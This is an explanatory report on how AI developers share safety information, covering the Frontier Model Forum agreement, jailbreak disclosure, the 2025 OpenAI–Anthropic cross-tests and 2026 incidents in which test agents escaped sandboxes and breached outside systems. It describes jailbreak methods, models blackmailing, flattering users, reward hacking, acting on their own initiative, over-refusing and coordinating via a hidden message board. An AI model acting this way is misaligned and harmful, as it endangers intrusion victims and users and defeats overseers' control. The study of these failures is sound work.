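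Oil companies are a closer comparison because they compete and guard their technology. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill, a presidential commission suggested that the industry create its own version of INPO. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* quotes the commission's warning that the industry's reputation "ultimately turn[s] on its lowest-performing members", but notes that companies would legitimately worry about exposing proprietary information. Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that offshore companies will not reduce risks adequately without effective government oversight, but that oversight is not enough on its own. In 2011 the industry set up a safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for oil companies. An AI safety body in a similar position would have to persuade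 the public that its advice put safety before its members' interests.

The largest gap is probably the lack of a regulator. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under rules that the government can approve or change. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body on the same model in July 2026, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also want a single body to set standards, though the three leaders disagree about how much power the government should have. A government supervisor could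 back such a body with its authority, as the nuclear regulator backed INPO at Peach Bottom.

INPO now faces some of the same difficulty. Dozens of new companies, many started by technology entrepreneurs, hope to build reactors in the United States. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. He wanted to know more about how the regulator would oversee very small reactors, and thought adapting INPO's model to smaller designs needed careful consideration. Another, Oklo, which has had support from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hopes to join. The newcomers were not in the industry during the Three Mile Island accident, and most have never run a reactor, so they see the burden of INPO's inspections before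 any benefit. The established operators are exposed to the newcomers' mistakes whether or not the newcomers join.

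## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, 2025 to 2026

The Frontier Model Forum runs a standing channel through which six frontier developers can warn one another. Its members have far fewer duties than INPO's. They choose what to share, and the Forum's publications do not mention inspectors who check whether a company acted on a warning.

### How the agreement came about

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and told it to build secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined later. The companies signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the launch. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to determine what the companies could share and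 what legal protection they needed.

The Forum also tried out the idea on findings that companies were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. These trials carried little risk because no one had to reveal a secret.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that all six members were party to the agreement (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). SpaceXAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among them, so they receive no warning through the channel of jailbreaks that might also work on their models.

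### What members may share, and for what purposes

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks and susceptibility to data poisoning.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who is behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
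- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human direction.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Recognise attacks and profile the people behind them |
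| Safe development of models | Train models to close known safety gaps, for example with artificial data |
| Incident response | Plan in advance for particular kinds of attack |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and support independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Write internal safety policies and procedures |
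| Monitoring and detection | Spot intruders, misuse and abnormal behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems |

The agreement puts selective sharing into a contract, but its limits on how companies use the information are hard to enforce. An engineer who reads a rival's account of a jailbreak may also learn something about how the rival's model handles long documents, and she cannot forget it when she next works on a product. If she used it, the rival would probably never find out. Companies therefore have a reason to remove technical detail from warnings before sending them, which can make the warnings less useful.

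The three categories exclude algorithmic secrets, as selective sharing requires. They also exclude release plans, so a company that fears a rival's launch cannot use the channel to learn whether it has time for another month of testing. However, exchanging launch dates could get both companies into trouble with competition law.

The agreement is less clear about whether it covers a model that deceives its developers or ignores their instructions while in use inside the company. A member could report this as a flaw in the model's intended functioning, or as a capability of concern if the model had acted without human direction. But the Forum's examples of flaws all involve someone attacking a model or trying to get past its safeguards, so a company that found its own model behaving this way could reasonably decide that the agreement did not apply.

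The Forum would leave most near-misses to voluntary channels, yet none of its three categories explicitly covers them either. When a near-miss involves an unreleased model, voluntary sharing might be the only way for other developers to learn about it in time.

### An invented example

Suppose Company A, a member of the Forum, finds a jailbreak. The companies, the jailbreak and the numbers below are invented.

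1. A tester at Company A finds that its model will help write malicious software if the request is hidden inside a long translation exercise. The trick works in 60 of 100 attempts.
2. Her colleagues classify the trick as a vulnerability. They describe the pattern and their results, but leave out customers' data and anything about how they trained the model.
3. They send the description to safety staff at the other members through the Forum's confidential channel.
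4. Company B tries the trick on its own model, and it works in 35 of 100 attempts.
5. Engineers at Company B write several thousand similar prompts and train the model to refuse them. They add others to the company's regular tests, and search its logs for customers who have already used the trick.
6. They test the model again, with prompts they did not use in training, and the trick now works in 2 of 100 attempts.

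Company B's engineers have used the information for safe development, model evaluation and monitoring, all of which the agreement permits. They may not use it to improve their model's translation, and the sales team may not use it to tell customers that Company A's model is unsafe. Company C, which is outside the Forum, remains exposed to the trick until its staff find it or somebody publishes it.

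Company A may never hear whether Company B repaired its model.

### What the Forum says it achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This information had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could come from either a researcher or an attacker.

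In May the Forum went further and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. The Forum did not say in either account how many warnings members had sent, whether all six had sent any, or how quickly recipients acted. Its description would fit anything from one useful warning a month to several a day.

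The Forum had made less progress with governments, although they were part of its original mandate. In February it still listed further channels to governments among its aims. Meserole told Congress in June that models' growing ability to find software flaws had followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone, but that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been "relatively low". He wanted officials to strengthen the Forum's channels and individual developers' own voluntary channels to the US government rather than create new ones. His testimony suggests that policymakers had not yet learned of this important trend through the existing channels.

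### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

Copying a model this way takes a very large number of answers. A company could try to avoid notice by spreading its requests over many accounts at several developers, so that each developer saw only a modest amount of odd traffic. If the developers compared accounts and patterns of questions, they could recognise that a single customer was behind them. One developer could also warn the others about a customer it had just banned. The agreement's category of threats seems broad enough to include this kind of copying, because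 it covers unauthorised access to models.

Meserole testified that distillation is a safety risk because a model trained on another's outputs can acquire that model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign governments could then use the copy for cyberattacks, and criminals could too if its makers released it openly. He said that efforts to protect American infrastructure would fail unless they also dealt with distillation.

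The strength of this case depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese models, and the three American developers had not published evidence of that. They could show only that people were making suspiciously large numbers of requests. Blocking those requests would also leave part of the danger in place. People who download an open-weight model can often train away its safeguards, so an openly released model with dangerous abilities is a problem whether or not its makers used distillation. Stopping distillation would mainly delay such models, though the delay would give defenders more time to repair their systems.

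The developers also have money at stake. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation was costing American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the cooperation as a defence of the companies' commercial edge, while businesses such as Airbnb and Pinterest were trying cheaper Chinese models. Those customers would be worse off if the effort kept prices high.

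Blocking someone from copying a model usually protects both safety and revenue, so it doesn't show which one motivated the developer. Cases that mainly threaten one or the other would be more informative. If a start-up copied a model's skill at customer service and kept strong safeguards, the original developer would lose sales but the public would be in little danger. If a small group extracted only a model's hacking skills and released them to everyone, the developer would lose almost nothing but the danger could be serious. Members who cared mainly about safety would put more effort into reporting the second case. The agreement is some evidence of that priority, because it allows members to profile threat actors only for safety and security purposes. But the Forum has not said what kinds of cases members report.

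A commercial motive can also strengthen the channel, because AI companies may maintain it more carefully if it saves them money. But they may use it mostly for threats to their income and neglect warnings that mainly protect other people.

The companies were sharing less about distillation than they wanted to, because they were unsure what competition law allowed. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on this and on export controls. He also wanted the government to say when it might have to publish information that companies had given it voluntarily.

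### A jailbreak that went to Washington

Members can also report a flaw in another member's model directly to the government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon's researchers found prompts that made it give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to block. Two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials and gave them a report on the jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic had to take it offline.

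Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and a fellow member of the Forum. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, and Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not unlock the model's abilities in general. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said officials had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

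Anthropic's engineers were best placed to repair this flaw, but nothing in the Forum's account of its agreement requires a member to tell them before telling the government. Telling the government can be the right decision, particularly if a developer refuses to repair a flaw. The companies and officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious this one was. When Anthropic put the model back into service, it called for a shared standard for judging severity and said it had begun developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

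Anthropic soon published a draft, which rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to its answers to four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn of it?

Each level is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new rates 0, regardless of the other answers. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

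Secrecy can also lower the rating, since a jailbreak known only to the developer and a trusted researcher scores 0 on the last question. This makes sense as a guide to urgency, because attackers cannot use a jailbreak they don't know. But the rating could rise suddenly if the jailbreak leaked, so a member that receives a low-rated warning still has reason to act on it.

In November 2026 the Forum released the first version of its own framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a common method for measuring the severity of attacks on a model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it resembles the software industry's scoring system for ordinary flaws and grades jailbreaks partly on the abilities they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. If members adopt it, they can tell one another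 which warnings to deal with first, and disputes like the one over Fable 5 could at least start from a shared scale.

In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists updates through the May paper, and none names an outside participant. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

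### Whether anyone outside can check it

The Forum says it limits the agreement to three categories so that it can bring together the engineers who work on those problems and spare them warnings they cannot use. It also argues that companies will share less if they fear that others will use their admissions against them. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

These are good reasons to keep the contents of warnings confidential, especially when the warnings describe working jailbreaks, but weaker reasons to withhold the total number of warnings. NASA publishes how many reports it has received from pilots, and a federal regulator oversees the plants that INPO rates in private. The Forum has not published totals, and no comparable regulator oversees its members, so outsiders have to rely on an industry body's account of its own success.

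Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave make the most specific criticism in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They want Forum members to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it.

They also identify an obstacle to warnings reaching the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers who find certain jailbreaks, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. A researcher whose jailbreak works on both companies' models may not be free to tell the second company. The first company could share the report through the Forum, but the researcher would have no way of knowing whether it had.

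Researchers can have even more trouble reaching companies outside the Forum. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request, and included evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

He and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports from anyone, rate them and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would publish how often each model had failed, how seriously, and how long the developer took to fix the failures. The clearinghouse would reach developers outside the Forum and let the public compare companies. It would also hold reports of many developers' worst flaws in one place, which would attract spies, and it would work only if developers cooperated.

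Independent tests give some idea of how much the members' safeguards still differ. In July 2026, 16 months after the agreement, FAR.AI tested four models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards on the Anthropic and OpenAI models held, while the testers broke those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using only defences that some developers already had in place.

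Google belongs to the Forum, so membership alone had not brought its model up to the level of the strongest members' models. The test cannot show whether Google missed a warning, received one but did not act on it, or decided that stronger safeguards would annoy too many legitimate users. It also cannot show how much worse the model might have been without the agreement.

The Forum could help answer these questions without revealing any jailbreaks. It could publish annual totals for each category, combined across six companies, which would disclose little about any one of them. A count of warnings could mislead, because members could increase it by sending trivial ones, and Meserole has asked for "signal rather than volume". The typical time between a serious warning and a repair would be harder to manipulate. To calculate it, the Forum would have to ask each recipient what it did in response,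 as INPO does.

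## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's members warn one another in private, so outsiders can't judge what the warnings achieve. In June and early July 2025, two of those members, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, which let the public inspect this exchange more closely. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies. Newer models have since superseded all six that the companies tested, so the scores are out of date, but the two reports still give an unusually detailed account of what rivals can learn by testing each other.

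### What each company could see

Each company tested the other's models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Neither saw how the other trained its models or what it was building next. Each relaxed some safeguards outside its own models, such as safety filters, because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, with fewer safeguards than they had in products like ChatGPT.

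| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Following the right instructions, jailbreaks, false answers, scheming | Misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight |
| Main method | Fixed sets of prompts and staged tasks | Long conversations with an AI agent playing the user |

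Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, explain that Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible with Anthropic's testing software. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anthropic also could not use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, but OpenAI did read Claude's reasoning and could sometimes see how it had arrived at a bad answer.

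### OpenAI's tests of Claude

The two companies' models differed most in how often they declined to answer. When OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more false statements.

On one set of short questions, the Claude models refused to answer more often than o3 and so made fewer errors in total, but the answers they did give were about as likely to be wrong as o3's. If half of the answers were wrong, for example, a model that refused 70 questions out of 100 would give 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that refused 10 would give 45 of each.

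To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. An automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors.

Claude was most vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense. Both Claude models answered a question about the most effective ways to promote racism once OpenAI asked what had worked "in the past". OpenAI's o3 was less vulnerable to this phrasing, but o4-mini answered when asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors.

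In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving them the answer. The most successful attack, a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, fooled all but one of the models. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning on, although reasoning models generally did well in the exercise.

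The Claude models did best at following the right instructions. They matched o3's perfect score on one test of keeping a password secret and slightly outperformed o3 when users tried to talk a model out of its developer's rules.

OpenAI also looked for scheming, such as lying about a forbidden action, by running 13 staged tasks 100 times each. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Some models detected that they were being tested, so they might have behaved differently in real use.

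### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic's main tool was an AI agent, built on Claude, that played the user in more than 1,000 long conversations, which another copy of Claude scored. The most serious result was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, when their instructions encouraged them to cooperate, gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make bombs, plan terrorist attacks or buy nuclear materials. A simple request was usually enough. Opus 4 sometimes did the same but resisted more, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious.

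Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst conversations, a model urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions after a few more messages. This was most common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. Even o3 once went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed an oncologist was poisoning them.

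Needless refusals were rare in Anthropic's tests. Its grader found clear examples in about 4% of o3's conversations and less than 1% of Sonnet 4's. OpenAI's tests had made Claude look overcautious, while Anthropic's made o3 look more cautious than Claude. The results are compatible, because OpenAI asked for obscure facts and Anthropic asked for help with tasks that sounded risky. Someone who read only one of the reports would get a one-sided view of how cautious the models are.

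Anthropic also used fictional scenarios in which a model had a chance to blackmail someone. After Anthropic adapted the scenarios for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic warned against comparing these figures with those for other models. It considered the scenarios useful for showing that a behaviour can occur, but not for comparing how misaligned models are.

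A different auditing agent, which chose for itself how to probe the models, investigated each one 50 times. Here o3 did no better than the Claude models, although it had often matched or beaten them in the main tests. The companies' relative results depended partly on how Anthropic had designed the test.

### What the companies learned

Neither company named a serious flaw in its own models that it had learned about only from its rival. OpenAI said the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, but it valued tests in areas it had not prioritised, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative. In one of Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters about unfair rationing, though nobody had told it to. Anthropic said it had gained new evidence about how robust its models were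 and how they followed instructions, but gave no specific example.

Both companies also found flaws in their own tests. OpenAI's grader tended to mark a response as a failure when a model politely steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing outright. It made this mistake more often with Claude, so OpenAI might have underestimated the problem if it had tested only its own models. Anthropic found that its testing software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage by making them call tools in a format designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of conversations.

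Both companies reported improvements, but neither clearly attributed them to the exercise. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, made fewer false statements and resisted misuse better. It launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the testing ended, so most of that work was probably already under way. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. To reduce sycophancy, it had also changed the standing instructions it gave its models.

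### No outside referee

The companies tested only models that were already public, so the tests came too late to protect the first users. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that months of use would already have revealed most major surprises. But a rival's testers would be more useful before release, when a developer can still fix a dangerous model or hold it back.

Many of the tests were also designed around weaknesses in the testing company's own models. OpenAI had found some of its prompts by attacking its own models, so it expected Claude to do well on those prompts. Anthropic had written its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. A company that tests a rival this way can easily overlook weaknesses that only the rival's models have.

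The grading may also have been biased. Claude scored conversations with both companies' models and could have favoured answers that resembled its own, even though Anthropic usually hid which model had written them.

The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. That gave each a chance to correct the other's mistakes and to argue for softer wording. No outsider chose the tests, checked the scores or could publish a finding that a company wanted to leave out. Anthropic's report on Opus 4's sycophancy is a sign of candour, but readers have only the companies' word that they left out nothing important.

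Press coverage sometimes dropped careful qualifications. Anthropic wrote that o3 and o4-mini were aligned "as well or better than our own models overall" and advised against precise comparisons. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported simply that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's models. A company that expects such headlines has a commercial reason to avoid testing that might favour its rival.

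### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August, between the testing and the publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. It said OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of GPT-5's launch. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety.

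Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access to its own models in return.

Anthropic had been wary of OpenAI even during the tests. In June it withdrew most access to Claude from Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited limited computing power but added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

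Safety testing is hard to separate from competitive research because the same comparison can serve both. Wired reported that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on programming, creative writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. If Claude handled conversations about self-harm better, OpenAI could use the results to make ChatGPT both safer and more attractive to customers. Anthropic could not tell from the questions alone what OpenAI would do with the answers.

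Despite the dispute, both companies published their reports 26 days later. But the dispute showed how vulnerable a tester is when its access depends on a rival's goodwill, because a rival that disliked the findings could end the access and cite its terms of service. A contract that specified which tests were allowed and required notice before ending access would offer some protection.

### Whether cross-testing became regular

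Cross-testing does not seem to have become a regular practice. Anthropic had expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they took a lot of organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. The two companies were discussing a binding agreement in September 2026, more than a year after the first tests, but Rai noted that it was not complete and that its details could change. In November, Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that built the models. Researchers at Amazon, a rival, had also jailbroken Claude Fable 5 that June, but Amazon reported the jailbreak to the government.

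According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, the proposed agreement would again provide API access to commercial models. Testing would therefore still begin only after release, which was the main limitation of the 2025 exercise. Neither company would keep the other's data, which would make adversarial distillation harder. But testers need a record of each failure to prove that it happened and to check whether a later model still has the flaw. They could give their records to the model's developer before deleting them, though they would then have to trust the developer to keep them.

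In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that companies cooperate more closely by developing and running standardised tests together, to avoid blind spots that a single company might have. OpenAI also wanted more standardisation after the 2025 exercise, and thought that government testing institutes could help.

Companies can also publish their tests for anyone to use, which Anthropic considered easier to scale up than testing each other's models. Anthropic released several of the tools behind its 2025 report, and later published Petri, a program that uses AI agents to audit other models. A rival can run these tools on an unreleased model without showing Anthropic the model or the results. But the rival can also train its model to pass the published tests, or report only favorable results.

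### What rivals learn from independent evaluators

An independent evaluator can examine several competitors without passing one company's secrets to another. In October 2025, METR published reviews of work by OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other. One covered how OpenAI had assessed the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download. The other covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of whether its models might sabotage people's work. The report put the risk of such behaviour contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". OpenAI could read that conclusion and METR's opinion of it, but did not get to question Anthropic's models or staff itself.

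A rival that does its own testing learns more because it sees every answer and can follow up on anything odd, and its engineers may recognise a fault from their own models. This makes cross-testing useful for finding flaws, but it also makes companies reluctant to give rivals access to their newest systems. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, while the agreement they were negotiating with each other covered only commercial models.

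Evaluators can also compare companies that have never agreed to test one another. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, publishes rates of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing its task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of only 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, had a rate of 62.8%, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, had one of 50.9%. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, though it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it assesses.

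Google can see from these figures that it has a problem OpenAI has largely avoided on the same 25 scenarios, but it will learn how OpenAI did so only if OpenAI chooses to explain.

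## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models and data. Reward hacking led to the break-in. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each acknowledged a case of their own. The companies run similar tests, and several use the same testing contractor, so a quick warning from one could have helped the others find or prevent the same problem.

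### Who found out, and when

The table gives the main dates, all in 2026. One case happened during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates models. Another involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Irregular is the testing contractor. A dash means the date is not established.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned | Victims learned | A government learned | Public learned |
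|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Of the attack by 16 July, of its source by 21 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | Of the attack on 16 July, of its source on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI's model breaches a website in Irregular's tests | – | 29 July | By 4 August | – | 4 August |
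| OpenAI's model exceeds the limits of an AISI test | 25–28 July | 3 August | – | 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model breaches a company | – | – | – | – | 5 August |
| Google's case | May | – | – | – | September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | 10 September | – |

In the two cases with the most complete dates, the delay in disclosure was mostly from before the developer knew anything was wrong. OpenAI told the public a day after linking its agents to the attack, but the attack had ended a week before that. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches six days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks.

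The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened that delay only if the developer had known about the incident and not reported it. If nobody had noticed the incident, better monitoring would have been needed instead.

### Hugging Face spoke first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly before it knew the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access credentials. It did not yet know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The agents actually belonged to a leading developer, which had lowered their safeguards for a test.

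Hugging Face's response was harder because it did not know the source of the attack. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. After OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack, it gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence. OpenAI could have offered that help days earlier if it had known it was involved.

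OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day they connected them to the attack. Hugging Face's public notice probably helped, because staff knew from it that there was an attack to look for.

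OpenAI's first notice did not cover everyone the agents had affected. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying service owners. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Reuters report that the agents had also compromised a customer of the cloud company Modal. But waiting for a complete account would have left Hugging Face and other developers uninformed for weeks.

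### A warning that got lost inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May, before the attack, one team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. The people leading the investigation did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed.

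OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's explanation is believable, since a warning was lost inside a company in much the same way before the Three Mile Island accident. But it doesn't excuse the delay, because a developer can decide in advance who must be told when an agent gets past its restrictions.

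OpenAI quickly told a software supplier about a flaw in the supplier's product that the agents had exploited. It had done so by 8 July, following the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. But OpenAI seems to have had no similar routine for reporting what the agents themselves were doing, even between its own teams.

### One company's notice sends others to their records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three breaches. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

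Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. In the most serious case, a model had taken login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, some of it since April, but nobody had a reason to look for it until OpenAI's announcement. That announcement revealed nothing that would help a rival build a stronger model. This is the best evidence in any of the 2026 cases that sharing information about an incident can make another developer safer.

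Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. It told Irregular about the breaches on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own case the next day and blamed an error by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reports from unnamed sources that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

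OpenAI's announcement therefore led, within two weeks, to the disclosure of at least one other developer's breaches and of another breach by an OpenAI model. It may also have led to Meta's disclosure, but Meta could have learned of its case independently. Google did not confirm the May case until September. If Google searched for breaches in July, it either missed that case or did not disclose it promptly.

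Four days after the announcement, on 25 July, AISI nonetheless began a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access, because real attackers have it. AISI told the agents which systems were off limits but not how they could use the internet. It later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved one or more models from another developer. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying the models exceeded the limits "to an extent and severity that we did not anticipate".

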